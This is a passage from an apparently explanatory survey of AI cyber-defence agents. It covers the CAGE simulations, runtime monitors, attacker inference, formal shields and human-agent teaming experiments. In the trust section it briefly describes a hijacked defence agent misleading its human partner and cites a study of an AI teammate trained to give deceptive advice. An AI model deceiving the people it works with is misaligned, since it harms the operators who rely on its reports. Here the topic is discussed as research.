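Here $\rho$ is a threshold that the designer chooses. To build the record, the researchers ran 10,000 rounds of 100 steps against each standard attacker, which took about 27 hours per attacker. They store the resulting million transitions in what they call a probabilistic neural network, which works much like a large table. It finds the entries that match the previous observation and action, and returns the observations that followed, with their frequencies.

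The threshold was almost unusable for adjusting the monitor's sensitivity. With $\rho$ set to zero, the monitor flags only changes that never occurred in the record, and it raised an alarm in 15 of 1,000 new rounds against the exploring attacker and in one of 1,000 against the direct one. An operator would regard these as false alarms, because the attackers were the same as in training. With $\rho$ at 0.00001, the monitor raised an alarm in all 1,000 rounds against the exploring attacker and in 782 against the direct one. If the probability is a share of the whole record, that threshold flags any change seen fewer than ten times in a million steps, and almost every round contains one that rare. Samaddar and colleagues therefore kept $\rho$ at zero.

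The monitor therefore tests whether exactly the same change has happened before. This works in CAGE 2 because an observation has only 52 bits, four per machine, and the simulator produces only a small fraction of the possible combinations. On a company network with hundreds of machines and real employees, almost every observation would be new.

When the attacker switched strategy, the monitor raised an alarm on the next step. The tree then restored the affected machine and changed to the other defence policy a step later. With this restore, a round contained at most two out-of-distribution steps. Without it, the agent kept running into unfamiliar situations even after changing policy, because the new policy had never started from the network the old one left behind. In another test, the researchers removed everything the agent had learned about the direct attacker, and the monitor flagged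 many more steps per round.

Samaddar and colleagues describe the detection as prompt, but they do not report how many switches the monitor missed, so its accuracy cannot be compared with that of other monitors. The only errors they count are false alarms against familiar attackers.

Their stated aim is a trustworthy agent that hands unfamiliar situations over to human experts. But the tree they built automatically restores the machine when there is an alarm, and no person took part in the experiments. A real handover would raise questions that don't come up in the simulator. Someone has to decide what the agent does while the expert reads the alarm, since the attacker won't wait. The expert would also need to know which machine is behaving strangely and how, but the alarm only shows that a combination of 52 bits is new. Calling Restore the safe action makes sense in the simulator, where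 the penalty is one point, but restoring a real operational server would stop the factory.

A monitor can also raise no alarms while the agent performs badly, because the record of the agent's training includes its bad habits. Claypoole and colleagues found that CARDIFF often restored machines when a simple Remove would have worked, and a monitor trained on CARDIFF's rounds would count those restores as normal.

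The Vanderbilt group has also run its runtime checks on an emulated version of the CAGE 2 network, according to a project update on SoS-VO, a website for security research. The emulation differed from the simulator, but the update includes no figures, so it is unclear how many alarms this difference alone would cause.

### Working out what the attacker did

An alarm is more useful if the operator also learns what the attacker is doing. In *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to infer the attacker's last move from two consecutive observations and the defender's action between them.

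One network produces a short list of numbers that summarises whatever the defender's own action can't explain. A second network reconstructs the later observation from the earlier one, the defender's action and those numbers. Training the two together pushes the numbers to represent the attacker's hidden move. A third network learns to produce the same numbers, and a fourth translates them into a named action, a target machine and a subnet. This translation needs the true labels, which the researchers took from the simulator.

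| Attacker | Accuracy by machine | Accuracy by subnet |
|---|---|---|
| Heads straight for the operational server | 95.28% | 99.82% |
| Explores machine by machine | 77.71% | 97.49% |
| Switches from exploring to direct | 83.83% | 95.85% |

An operator who almost always knows the right subnet can tell whether the attacker is still among the user machines, which could be very valuable. The researchers also turned the observations into a simple intrusion level, with 1 point for each machine under ordinary user access and 10 for each under full control. Out of 10,000 steps, at least one machine was under full control on 82 steps against the exploring attacker and on 903 against the direct one, so the defence needs work against the direct attacker.

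The accuracy probably depends as much on the attackers' fixed habits as on evidence from the network. In Le and Stadler's model, the attacker's search for machines on a subnet leaves no trace, so only knowledge of what usually comes next in the script can reveal that move. This would fail against an attacker with other habits. The tree makes some allowance for that. If the agent has no learned model for the current attacker, a separate branch records the transitions for people to analyse later. Those transitions would still need labels, which real intruders don't supply.

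### When the attacker learns new moves

These experiments all use the two attackers that came with CAGE 2, either alone or one after the other. Another study by the group, *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos, 2026), adds a flooding attack, which overwhelms a machine's services, and a stealthy exploit. The defender's routine monitoring detects the ordinary exploit 95% of the time and the stealthy one only 10%.

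Nobody knew how an attacker would best use these moves, so the researchers had to train one. The usual CAGE 2 reward gives an attacker little information about whether it is getting closer to its target, so they replaced it with a reward based on a behaviour tree. The tree uses an older idea, the reward machine, which is a small diagram of stages where the agent earns a reward when its actions move it from one stage to another. Each leaf of the attacker's tree is a reward machine with three stages: Running, Failure and Success.

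The tree first rewards the attacker for flooding at least three machines as a distraction. It then rewards moving from the user machines to an enterprise server and on to the operational server, and finally rewards disrupting that server repeatedly. In the full version, the attacker's input also includes the current branch of the tree, which identifies the stage of the plan.

The researchers tested this attacker against a version of KEEP trained on the original CAGE 2 attackers. KEEP had earlier served as a baseline in CAGE 4. Attacker success is the share of steps on which the attacker disrupted the operational server.

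| Attacker's new moves | Attacker success, KEEP as trained | Attacker success, KEEP retrained | Defender's reward, as trained | Defender's reward, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −42.1 | −35.9 |
| Flooding | 0.43 | 0 | −392.4 | −21.3 |
| Stealthy exploit | 0.71 | 0.08 | −757.5 | −55.2 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0 | −894.1 | −39.7 |

A defender that had never let the standard attackers disrupt the operational server lost it on 71% of steps once the attacker could exploit machines quietly. Retraining against the new attacker restored most of the defender's performance but made it slightly worse against the old ones. KEEP's reward against the direct attacker fell from −14.9 to between −17.8 and −24.9, depending on which new moves the retraining included.

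CARDIFF's result is more worrying because the attacker used only moves that had been in CAGE 2 from the start. The two standard attackers never disrupted the operational server against CARDIFF, but an attacker trained with the tree-based reward did so on 66% of steps. An attacker trained with the usual reward did so on only 3%, so anyone who tested CARDIFF with that attacker would have found it nearly safe.

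Evidence that a defence agent works therefore applies only to the attackers, attacker moves and sensor detection rates under which it was gathered. When any of these changes, the evidence no longer applies, even if the agent's software hasn't changed. This is true of a competition score, a monitor's record of normal behaviour and an acceptance test for a military agent. It is also true of the retrained KEEP, which the researchers tested against the same attacker it had trained against. They didn't train a new attacker to look for its new weaknesses.

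The 2024 monitor may not help much here because it receives only the defender's observations. When an exploit goes undetected nine times out of ten, those observations often look as they would on a quiet network. The group hasn't published a test of the monitor against the new moves.

### Two specifications in words and in logic

Instead of asking how well an agent scores, an owner can write down what it must always do and check for that. Two requirements that a factory might set for the CAGE 2 defender are:

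- Never restore the operational server without approval.
- Answer every detected compromise of a server within $k$ steps.

Temporal logic expresses such requirements precisely enough for a program to check. The symbol $\Box$ means "at every step", the arrow means "if … then", and $\Diamond_{\le k}$ means "now or at some point in the next $k$ steps". The first requirement becomes

$$\Box\,(\text{restore}_{\text{op}} \rightarrow \text{approved})$$

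and the second, for each server $j$, becomes

$$\Box\,(\text{detected}_j \rightarrow \Diamond_{\le k}\,\text{answered}_j)$$

Both are safety properties, so a finite log is enough to prove a violation. Without the deadline, the agent would only have to answer eventually, and a finite log could not prove a violation because the answer might still come.

To write the formulas, the owner must decide what the words mean. "Approved" could refer to this restore or to any restore in the next hour. "Answered" should mean that the action took effect, since CAGE 4 discards orders that reach a busy agent. "Detected" is the most misleading of the three, because the second formula requires nothing for compromises the defender never sees. An agent facing the stealthy exploit could satisfy that formula perfectly and still lose the network.

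The two rules can also contradict each other. Once the attacker has full control of the operational server, Restore is the only remedy. If the defender detects this at night and nobody approves the restore within $k$ steps, no agent can obey both rules, however well trained. The owner has to guarantee that someone will reply in time, accept a weaker response such as alerting the analyst on duty, or decide which rule takes priority.

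### What each kind of check can establish

Model checking explores every possible sequence of events in a model and either proves that a specification holds or produces a sequence that breaks it. If the model includes probabilities, model checking can calculate how likely a violation is. *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (2021) turned a trained agent's policy into a chain of states with known transition probabilities, then used the program PRISM to calculate how likely the agent was to reach its goal within 100 steps. The same method could calculate how likely a defence agent is to respond to a compromise within $k$ steps. However, the agent in the paper was moving between locations, and CAGE 2 has far too many states to explore in full, so a checker would need a much simpler model of the network.

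Neural-network verification aims to prove that a trained network's output has a certain property for every input in a given range. This suits the approval rule, which concerns one decision at a time. If the agent received approval as an extra input, a verifier could try to prove that restoring the operational server is never the agent's top choice while that input is zero. But an agent trained with PPO often picks its actions at random, using probabilities that are never exactly zero, so the proof would guarantee compliance only if the agent always took its top choice. Verifying single decisions isn't enough for the deadline, because whether an answer arrives in time also depends on how the computer network changes between steps.

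A shield sits between the agent and the network and blocks actions that would violate the specification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presented a way to generate shields automatically from temporal logic. A shield doesn't depend on how the learning algorithm works, but it needs at least an approximate model of when each action is unsafe. This is easy for the approval rule because the shield just blocks one action whenever there is no approval. For the deadline, the shield has to look ahead and keep the agent out of any position where it can no longer answer in time.

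| Method | Restore only with approval | Answer within $k$ steps | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Proof, counterexample or probability of a violation | The same | A model of the network, the attacker and the agent |
| Neural-network verification | Proof about each decision | No proof on its own | The trained network and the range of inputs |
| Shield | Prevents violations | Prevents them if an answer is always possible | The approval signal; for the deadline, also a model of the network and attacker |
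| Runtime monitor | Reports violations | Reports missed deadlines and can warn shortly before | Accurate logs |

The runtime monitor in the table compares the agent's actions with the specification. The Vanderbilt monitor checks only whether a situation is familiar, so it would not flag an unapproved restore if the agent had often restored the server in training.

A behaviour tree makes the approval rule easy to enforce. An engineer could put the condition "Approved?" before Restore in a sequence, so that the tick never reaches Restore without approval. This would work as a shield, and anyone could confirm it by reading the tree. But in the Vanderbilt tree with the monitor, two branches lead to a Restore: the mitigation branch and the "safe" action after an alarm. If an engineer guarded only the mitigation branch, the other branch could still run Restore without approval in unfamiliar situations.

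### What researchers have proved about networks

Formal checks of network-defence agents are rare. No published work seems to have applied neural-network verification to a trained network defender, or model checking to one in CAGE 2. According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even shielding has rarely been applied in reinforcement-learning research, although its theory is well developed.

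The clearest proof concerns a network of five machines. Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, model a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. Each machine is clean, compromised without the defender's knowledge, compromised and detected, isolated, or destroyed. Attacker and defender take turns, and every action has a certain outcome. The specification for the defender is

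$$\Box\,\neg(\text{database bad} \wedge \text{backup bad}) \;\wedge\; \Box\,(\text{active} \ge 3)$$

The first specification requires that the database and the backup server are never both compromised or destroyed at the same time, and that at least three machines are always active. The second limits the attacker to two destructive actions.

To find out whether a defence exists, their program starts with the set $A_0$ of all states that violate the defender's specification and works backwards. It adds every state where the attacker moves next and some permitted move leads into the set, and every state where the defender moves next and all moves lead into the set. For instance, if the attacker holds the database, can reach the backup server and moves next, the defender has already lost. The program repeats this step until the set stops growing. From any state outside the final set, the defender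 has a strategy that works against every permitted attack.

The model has $5^5 \times 2 \times 6 \times 4 = 150{,}000$ states, which combine the machines' conditions, whose turn it is, and how far each specification has progressed. Of these, 100,000 already violate the specification. Working backwards from them for four rounds ruled out another 26,270, leaving 23,730 states from which the defender can stay safe, including the starting state. The same calculation gives the shield, a table of the actions that keep the defender within those safe states. On average, the shield permits about 72% of the defender's 25 actions.

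The proof covers unknown attackers as well as known ones, as long as they use only the moves in the model. But it proves less than a network owner might assume. Compromised machines count as active, so an attacker may hold several of the five without violating anything. Hsain and Almuhammadi showed this by letting a learning attacker and a learning defender play within the limits of the shield. All five versions of the network they tested passed the formal check. On average, 80.7% of machines were clean in the version with a forgotten VPN link removed, but only 22.7% were clean when nearly all machines were connected to each other.

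The proof also assumes that both players can see the whole state of the network. The shield therefore uses information that the defender wouldn't have, including whether a machine is "compromised without the defender's knowledge". In CAGE 2, and on any real network, the agent would have to guess which row of the table applies, and the guarantee would no longer hold if it guessed wrong.

Like test results, proofs may no longer hold when the attacker changes, but here the effect is predictable. Hsain and Almuhammadi prove that restricting the attacker never shrinks the set of safe states, so giving the attacker more moves never enlarges it. An owner therefore has to repeat the check after every new attack technique. In their example, lifting the limit on destructive actions reduced the number of safe states from 23,730 to 20,526. The starting state was still safe, so defence remained possible,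 but with a stricter shield. On five machines, each analysis took about ten minutes, including training both players. Each additional machine multiplies the number of states by at least five, so this approach can't simply scale to a company network.

*Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021) describes an earlier system that comes close to a shield inside a learning defender. In a simulated setting such as a smart electricity grid, sensors watch the connections between devices, and the defender can rebuild suspicious devices. Before the defender acts, a solver checks whether the action can meet all the requirements, such as staying within the sensors' energy budget and keeping a minimum number of sensors on every device. If it can't, the defender receives a penalty and proposes another action within the same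 step.

Some requirements depend on effects that nobody can know in advance, such as network delays. The system checks these only after the action, when a penalty can improve later behaviour but can't undo the violation. The agent can also add its own requirements. If ending a certain connection always does too much harm, it learns to leave that connection alone. That may be sensible, but an attacker could benefit from such a connection, so people would need to review these rules. Dutta and colleagues report that the agent defeated various attackers in 99% of cases. This figure measures defence, not how often the agent broke requirements that it could check only afterwards.

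### Mission objectives turned into plans

Temporal logic sets limits and leaves the agent to choose its actions within them. An operator may find it more natural to state a mission and let software break it down into steps, which is how belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents work. A BDI agent's beliefs are what it holds to be true about the network, its desires are the goals it could pursue, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to.

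*A Goal-Driven Approach to Support Decision-Making with Incomplete Information in Cyber Operations* (Dawoud, Mahala and colleagues, 2023) applies this design to operations that people and software carry out together. The operator specifies the objectives, and the system has limited freedom to refine them into plans it can execute. A shared vocabulary, or ontology, links the operator's concepts to the system's data, so that "payroll service" refers to the same thing in both. Probabilities represent the agent's uncertainty about its own situation and the effects of its actions. In a case study, Dawoud and colleagues found that their approach could outperform a traditional BDI agent with little extra information from the programmer.

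For example, an operator might ask the system to keep payroll running while it investigates an intrusion. The system could divide this request into keeping the database reachable and finding out how the attacker got in, then plan to analyse the web server and place decoys around the database. The operator may not want to settle every detail in advance. *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents* (undated) describes agents that adopt a goal before it is fully specified and use stated preferences to choose a concrete version when they need one. An operator could specify that they prefer restoring the web server to restoring the database when either would meet the goal.

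Unlike a reward function, the plan gives every action a stated purpose. If it includes restoring the database server, the operator can trace that action to the goal of keeping payroll running, notice the contradiction and object before the restore begins. But a plan can break a goal down sensibly and still fail or include a forbidden action. The approval rule would still be useful, and a planner makes it easier to apply because software can search the finished plan for an unapproved restore before the agent acts.

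## People and agents defending together in the laboratory: the Carnegie Mellon and Rutgers experiments

In the work described so far, people wrote reward functions, set priorities, supplied rules and specified limits, but did not work beside a defence agent during an attack. Two university groups have studied people in simulated attacks. The Dynamic Decision Making Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University studies how people defend a small version of the CAGE network, and builds agents meant to decide as people do. Researchers at Rutgers University tested whether forecasts of an attacker's moves help people choose what to protect.

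### Deciding from remembered cases

The Carnegie Mellon agents use instance-based learning, a theory of how people make decisions from experience that Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere published in 2003. The agent stores each experience as an instance, which records the situation, the action it took and the result. To judge an action, it recalls what happened when it took that action in similar situations. As in human memory, recent and frequent experiences are the easiest to recall.

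The theory expresses this ease of recall as a number, the activation of instance $i$:

$$A_i = \ln \sum_{t_i} (t - t_i)^{-d} + \mu \sum_j (S_{ij} - 1) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $t$ is the current step and the $t_i$ are the earlier steps at which the agent had this experience. The decay $d$ is usually 0.5, so an experience from four steps ago counts half as much as one from the last step. $S_{ij}$ measures, from 0 to 1, how closely feature $j$ of the old situation resembles that of the current one, and $\mu$ sets how much a mismatch matters. The last term is random noise, which makes the agent vary its choices as people do.

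Activations then become probabilities of recall, and the agent averages the remembered results $x_i$ with those probabilities as weights. The average is the action's blended value, and the agent takes the action with the highest one:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{A_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{A_k/\tau}} \qquad V = \sum_i P_i\,x_i$$

Suppose a defender sees suspicious activity on an enterprise server. It remembers that Remove worked 4 steps ago and 16 steps ago, losing no points, but failed in the previous step, losing 10 points. Restore has always lost 4 points. The plain average for Remove is −3.3 points, so a defender that weighted all its experiences equally would choose Remove.

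The instance-based agent would choose differently. Its two successes together have an activation of $\ln(0.5 + 0.25) = -0.29$, and the recent failure has $\ln 1 = 0$. With the usual $\tau$ of about 0.35 and no noise, the agent recalls the failure with a probability of 0.69. The blended value of Remove is then −6.9, so the agent restores the server. If the failure happened on a different kind of machine and the mismatch lowers its activation by 0.5, the probability falls to 0.35, the blended value rises to −3.5, and Remove becomes the better choice.

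This agent can change what it does after a single step, while a defender trained with PPO needs many rounds before one bad experience affects its behaviour. In principle, an engineer could also list the remembered cases behind any of this agent's decisions, which is impossible with the weights of a neural network.

*Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game* (Du, Prebot and Gonzalez, 2024) applied the theory to the CAGE scenario. The situation consists of the current step number and, for each machine, the last activity seen and the known level of compromise. An action is a command applied to a machine, such as "remove" on a particular server. Because a mistake may not lose points until several steps later, another rule passes delayed results back to earlier decisions.

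### People play the defender

To find out whether people decide this way, Prebot, Du and Gonzalez built the Interactive Defense Game, in which people do the same task in a web browser. *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games* (2023) describes the game. The player acts as an analyst at a manufacturing company and sees a table of seven machines in three subnets, with each machine's last detected activity and level of compromise. The game has no decoys. At every step the player chooses Monitor, Analyze, Remove or Restore, clicks "Next", and sees how many points the step lost.

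The researchers recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Only 12 of them had a relevant master's degree and more than five years' experience in network operations and security. After two short practice rounds, each person played seven rounds of 25 steps, with no time limit. The researchers randomly assigned each player to face one of the two standard CAGE attackers, direct or exploring.

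| Average per round | Direct attacker | Exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 56.1 | 34.8 |
| Points a completely passive defender would lose | 160 | 100 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Steps needed to recover the server | 2.75 | 1.31 |
| Share of actions that repaired damage | 27% | 26% |
| Share that prevented an attack | 19% | 15% |
| Share spent monitoring or analysing | 48% | 45% |

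The direct attacker did more damage, and Prebot and colleagues conclude that it was initially harder to stop. But it could also do more damage to someone who never defended, and both groups lost about 35% of what they would have lost with no defence, so by that measure they did equally well.

Practice helped only against the direct attacker. As the seven rounds went on, players who faced it lost fewer points, suffered fewer disruptions and took more preventive actions. They didn't get significantly faster at recovering the operational server, so the improvement came from stopping the attacker earlier. The direct attacker takes the same short route every time, which makes its next move easier to guess. Players who faced the exploring attacker showed no reliable improvement, and by the end the two groups performed about equally.

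Players with a larger share of preventive actions tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.66). Part of this correlation comes from how Prebot and colleagues classified actions. They counted an action as preventive only if it blocked an attack, so failed attempts to anticipate the attacker did not count.

A common preventive move was to use Remove on a machine that the attacker was about to exploit. This may explain why CARDIFF, the top CAGE 2 entry, used most of its Removes on machines with no successful break-in. If the attacker moves first within a step, using Remove on its expected target can delete the intrusion before the step ends.

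Players with more security experience did slightly worse. They used Analyze more, and the researchers suspect they focused on it too much. On a real network, an experienced analyst has good reason to investigate before deleting anything, because a hasty deletion can destroy evidence or stop someone's work, but in the game investigating mostly uses up a turn. The correlations are weak and only a few players were experienced, but a defence agent that learned from the highest-scoring players would pick up habits better suited to the game than to defending a real network.

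### How closely the model matched

Du and colleagues ran 40 simulated instance-based defenders for 2,000 rounds in each of four conditions, with either attacker and with or without simulated ordinary users. They compared the results from the two conditions without ordinary users with those of the 120 people. Both the simulated defenders and the people lost more points against the direct attacker at first, but improved more against it with practice. The researchers had the simulation results before they ran the human experiment, and they registered in advance their prediction that people would initially do worse against the direct attacker.

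That is better than fitting a model to already known results, but the pattern is unsurprising. A defender that does nothing loses 60% more points against the direct attacker, so almost any poor defender will start worse against it and have more room to improve. An agent trained with PPO might well show the same two trends, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

People improved within seven rounds, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that people learned more efficiently than the model. The paper's title alludes to Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, but nobody in the study judged individual decisions. The researchers plan to test whether the model can predict what a particular person will do next. A teammate would need this ability, for example to avoid restoring a server that its human partner is about to restore.

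### The agent as a teammate

DDMLab (2025), the laboratory's annual review, describes a joint American and Australian project to build effective cybersecurity teams of people and AI agents. Du, Prébot and colleagues report the laboratory's experiment on such teams in *Experimental evaluation of cognitive agents for collaboration in human-autonomy cyber defense teams* (2025). They developed a Team Defense Game, in which a person and an agent protect a network together, and compared three kinds of agent. The cognitive agent chose its actions from remembered cases, the heuristic agent followed rules of thumb, and the third acted at random.

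Teams with the cognitive agent defended best, followed by those with the heuristic agent and then those with the random one. The cognitive agent adapted more to how its partner played, but it was less consistent and harder to predict than the heuristic agent. People had to do less when they worked with either the cognitive or the heuristic agent. The researchers warn that someone who leaves most of the work to the agent may rely on it too much.

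In a questionnaire after the game, people rated the two competent agents as more trustworthy and more cooperative than the random one. Their ratings were also higher when the team did better. People may have trusted agents because they were winning, so this doesn't show that trust improved the teamwork. People also tended to see themselves as responsible for the team's result. Du, Prébot and colleagues recommend agents that think somewhat like people but behave predictably or explain themselves, and that ask their partners for input.

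The ranking suggests that an adaptive agent can be a better teammate than a predictable one. But a random partner is a very low standard, and the heuristic agent might have come first with better rules. The ranking also doesn't show whether an agent should have a human partner at all, because that depends on how well each would have defended alone.

### Forecasting the attacker's next move

An agent can also help by supplying information and leaving the decision to a person. Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026), in *Bounded Reasoning*, tested this at Rutgers with a much simpler game. The network is an attack graph of six nodes, each a vulnerability in a cloud system with some data behind it. In each round, the defender chooses one node to protect, and the attacker chooses one to attack at the same time. The attacker gets the data only if it picks an unprotected node. The score is the share of all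 data that stays safe in each round.

The attacker uses the DQN algorithm to learn during the game and does not model the defender's thinking. The researchers describe the attacker using cognitive hierarchy theory, which ranks players by how many steps ahead they reason about each other. An attacker that learns only from its own results is at level 0, while a defender who works out the best reply to such an attacker is at level 1.

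Half of the players saw the graph, a table of payoffs, and the result of each round. The other half also saw probabilities on the edges of the graph. To calculate them, the software took each move $a$ that the attacker might make, worked out where it could lead, and weighted the outcome by how likely the attacker was to choose that move:

$$P(s' \mid s, d) = \sum_a P(s' \mid s, d, a)\;\pi_{\text{attacker}}(a \mid s)$$

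In this formula, $s$ is the current state of the graph, $s'$ the next one, and $d$ the defender's choice. The display didn't recommend a node, so players had to turn the probabilities into a decision themselves.

Eighty Mechanical Turk workers with jobs in software or IT services completed 40 rounds each, 40 people with forecasts and 40 without.

| Share of data protected | Gain with forecasts | 95% confidence interval | p |
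|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 rounds | 0.006 | −0.006 to 0.019 | 0.33 |
| Rounds 21–30 | 0.018 | −0.005 to 0.041 | 0.12 |
| Rounds 31–40 | 0.015 | −0.014 to 0.044 | 0.29 |

In the main comparison, which covered all 40 rounds, players with forecasts protected 85.9% of the data and players without them protected 85.3%. The p-value means that if forecasts made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in three. The comparisons for single stages were exploratory, and none was statistically significant either.

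### Why the forecasts may not have helped

The score has very little room for a better defender to stand out. A defender who picks nodes by rolling a die, against an attacker who does the same, loses data in five rounds out of six, and each loss is one sixth of the data on average. That protects

$$1 - \frac{5}{6} \times \frac{1}{6} \approx 0.861$$

of the data, slightly more than either group managed. The players weren't necessarily guessing, since the attacker became less random during the game and therefore harder to stop. But even good play gains little against a random attacker. If the most valuable node held 30% of the data, always protecting it would raise the score only to 0.883.

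There was also little strategy to forecast in the first ten rounds, because about two thirds of the attacker's moves were random. This share fell to 8% by the last ten rounds. The 40-round average therefore includes many rounds in which forecasting the attacker's strategy could not have helped much.

The experiment was also too small to reliably detect a modest benefit, although its result rules out a large one in this game. Statisticians often express a gap between two groups as $d$, the difference in means divided by the typical spread between individuals. With 40 people per group, Aref and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if $d$ was about 0.63 or more, and they observed 0.22. They estimate that they would need about 175 people per group to detect an effect of 0.3, and the same calculation gives about 325 for an effect of 0.22.

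The players also chose their own groups, because the researchers posted the two versions as separate tasks on the same morning and each worker took one. People who chose the version with forecasts may have differed from the others in skill or patience. Such a difference could equally have hidden a real benefit of the forecasts or created a false one.

Players with forecasts finished sooner, in a median of 255 seconds compared with 342 for players without them. The probabilities may have helped them find the important nodes faster, or the players may have followed the numbers without thinking much. Aref and colleagues suggest testing this by making some forecasts wrong on purpose. Players who follow the display blindly should then protect less data.

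### Repeating what worked

The clearest result was that people chose the same node again more often after a successful defence than after a failure. Without forecasts, they did so 27% of the time after a success and 8% after a failure. With forecasts, the figures were 36% and 13%. Someone choosing at random would repeat a node one time in six, or about 17%. The automated defenders, which played the same game against the same kind of attacker, showed no comparable pattern.

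Aref and colleagues interpret this using prospect theory, which holds that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They point out that a simpler habit of keeping what works and changing what doesn't would produce the same pattern. So would instance-based learning, in which the last round's result has the highest activation and therefore the most influence. The Rutgers data can't distinguish between these explanations.

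After a failed defence, players returned to the node they had just protected less often than chance would predict. Whatever the cause, an attacker that knew which node this was could exploit the habit, because it would have a slightly better chance of finding the node unprotected in the next round. An agent that knew its human partner had this habit could watch the node the person had just stopped protecting, but nobody has tested such an agent.

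The automated defenders were ahead of the people in rounds 11 to 20. In the last ten rounds, people with forecasts protected the most, followed by people without forecasts and then both automated defenders. The differences were small. The automated defenders also started with almost random play and had only the same 40 rounds to learn, so these results are weak evidence of how people would compare with an agent trained on millions of moves, as the CAGE 2 agents were.

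### Trust and reliance

Questionnaires such as the one in the Carnegie Mellon team experiment measure trust, a person's opinion of the agent. Trust can differ from reliance, which is what the person does with the agent's advice. For example, an analyst who distrusts an agent may still accept all its proposals late at night because checking them takes too long.

Researchers usually measure reliance by recording a person's decision, showing the agent's advice, and recording whether the person then changes the decision. Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate reliance on AI advice*, use two rates: how often people give up a wrong answer for the agent's right one, and how often they keep a right answer when the agent is wrong. Someone who accepts all the agent's advice scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

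The Rutgers game can't produce either rate, because the display never proposed a node for players to accept or reject. The method also suits alert triage better than a running defence, since asking operators to decide before they see the agent's advice gives the attacker more time.

Small details of a display can change how people use it. Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Is confidence all you need?* that showing an AI's confidence helped people when the confidence was accurate and harmed them when it wasn't. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* reports that, in simulated security operations centres, the wording of explanations and the number of high-confidence alerts could lead people to rely too much on a triage tool or to remain sceptical of it. An intruder who takes over a defence agent could also use it to mislead its human partner. Musaffar and colleagues (2025) showed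 in *Learning to Lie* that an AI teammate trained to give misleading advice can lower a team's score over several rounds.

### What complementarity requires

A team of a person and an agent shows complementarity if it does better than either would alone. Beating only the person is a much weaker result, because a good agent could do that without help.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 worse, on a scale similar to $d$, than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly from tasks where people had to decide between options. Tasks that involved creating content, such as text, showed more promise. Combinations tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short of it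 when it was the AI.

An invented example with 100 alerts shows what has to go right. An analyst alone judges 80 of them correctly, and an agent alone judges 85. They are both right on 70 alerts and both wrong on 5. On 15 alerts only the agent is right, and on 10 only the analyst is. If the analyst makes the final decision after seeing the agent's answer, the number of correct decisions is

$$70 + 15\,r_{\text{accept}} + 10\,r_{\text{keep}}$$

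where $r_{\text{accept}}$ and $r_{\text{keep}}$ are Schemmer and colleagues' two rates. An analyst who always defers to the agent gets 85, the same as the agent alone. One who tosses a coin whenever they disagree gets 82.5, which is worse. To beat the agent, the analyst has to settle more than 60% of the disagreements correctly, for instance by accepting the agent's correction in 12 of the 15 cases and overruling it in 5 of the 10, for a total of 87.

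So the analyst and the agent have to make different mistakes, and someone has to recognise whose answer is right. If the agent had been right on all 80 alerts that the analyst got right, and on five more, the analyst could have contributed nothing. An agent built to think like a person may make the right answer easier to recognise, if its partner can follow its reasoning. But the more closely it copies human decisions, the more often both will be wrong about the same alert.

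Analysts may contribute most when they know something the agent can't observe, such as that an apparent intrusion at night is the engineer making a repair. None of the laboratory games gives people this kind of knowledge, because everything the player knows about the network is on the screen and is also available to the software. The games therefore leave out the best reason to expect a person to improve on a good agent.

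No published network-defence experiment seems to have shown complementarity. The Interactive Defense Game tested people alone, and at Rutgers people and automated defenders played separately. The Carnegie Mellon team experiment put them on the same side, but its ranking of partners doesn't show that the best team would beat its better member working alone. Research on hacking contests has a similar gap. Most studies measure what AI systems can do in isolation, according to *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026). In May 2026 the German research centre ATHENE announced a project on how to improve collaboration between people and AI in cybersecurity, and TU Darmstadt's *Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity* (2026) gives as its motivation that working together doesn't automatically lead to better results.

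A convincing experiment would randomly assign people to defend alone or with a trained agent, and would run the same agent alone against the same attackers. If both partners can act in every step, the mixed team gets twice as many moves as a single defender, which alone might explain its success. To rule this out, the mixed team would also have to beat a team of two people and a team of two agents.

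Both games also pause until the player decides. The median Rutgers player with forecasts needed about six seconds per round, while an automated defender finished all 40 rounds in less than a tenth of a second. In a military exercise or a security operations centre, the attacker keeps moving while the operator reads the agent's proposal, so a team that outperforms the agent alone in a paused game could do worse than the agent alone there.

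## Trials with military operators: NATO's 2022 exercise and Britain's ARCD programme

A warship or an armoured vehicle may have nobody on board who can judge a defence agent's proposal. Armed forces have therefore considered giving agents more freedom than most companies would. They have also had to work out how a commander can set limits for an agent that may lose contact. The main sources on NATO's work are a research group's technical report and a peer-reviewed conference paper. Most public information about the British programme comes from the contractors who carried it out.

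### An agent for a vehicle that may be cut off

Between 2016 and 2019, a NATO research group designed an Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent, or AICA. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) sets out the parts such an agent needs and how they fit together, so that member countries could build compatible versions.

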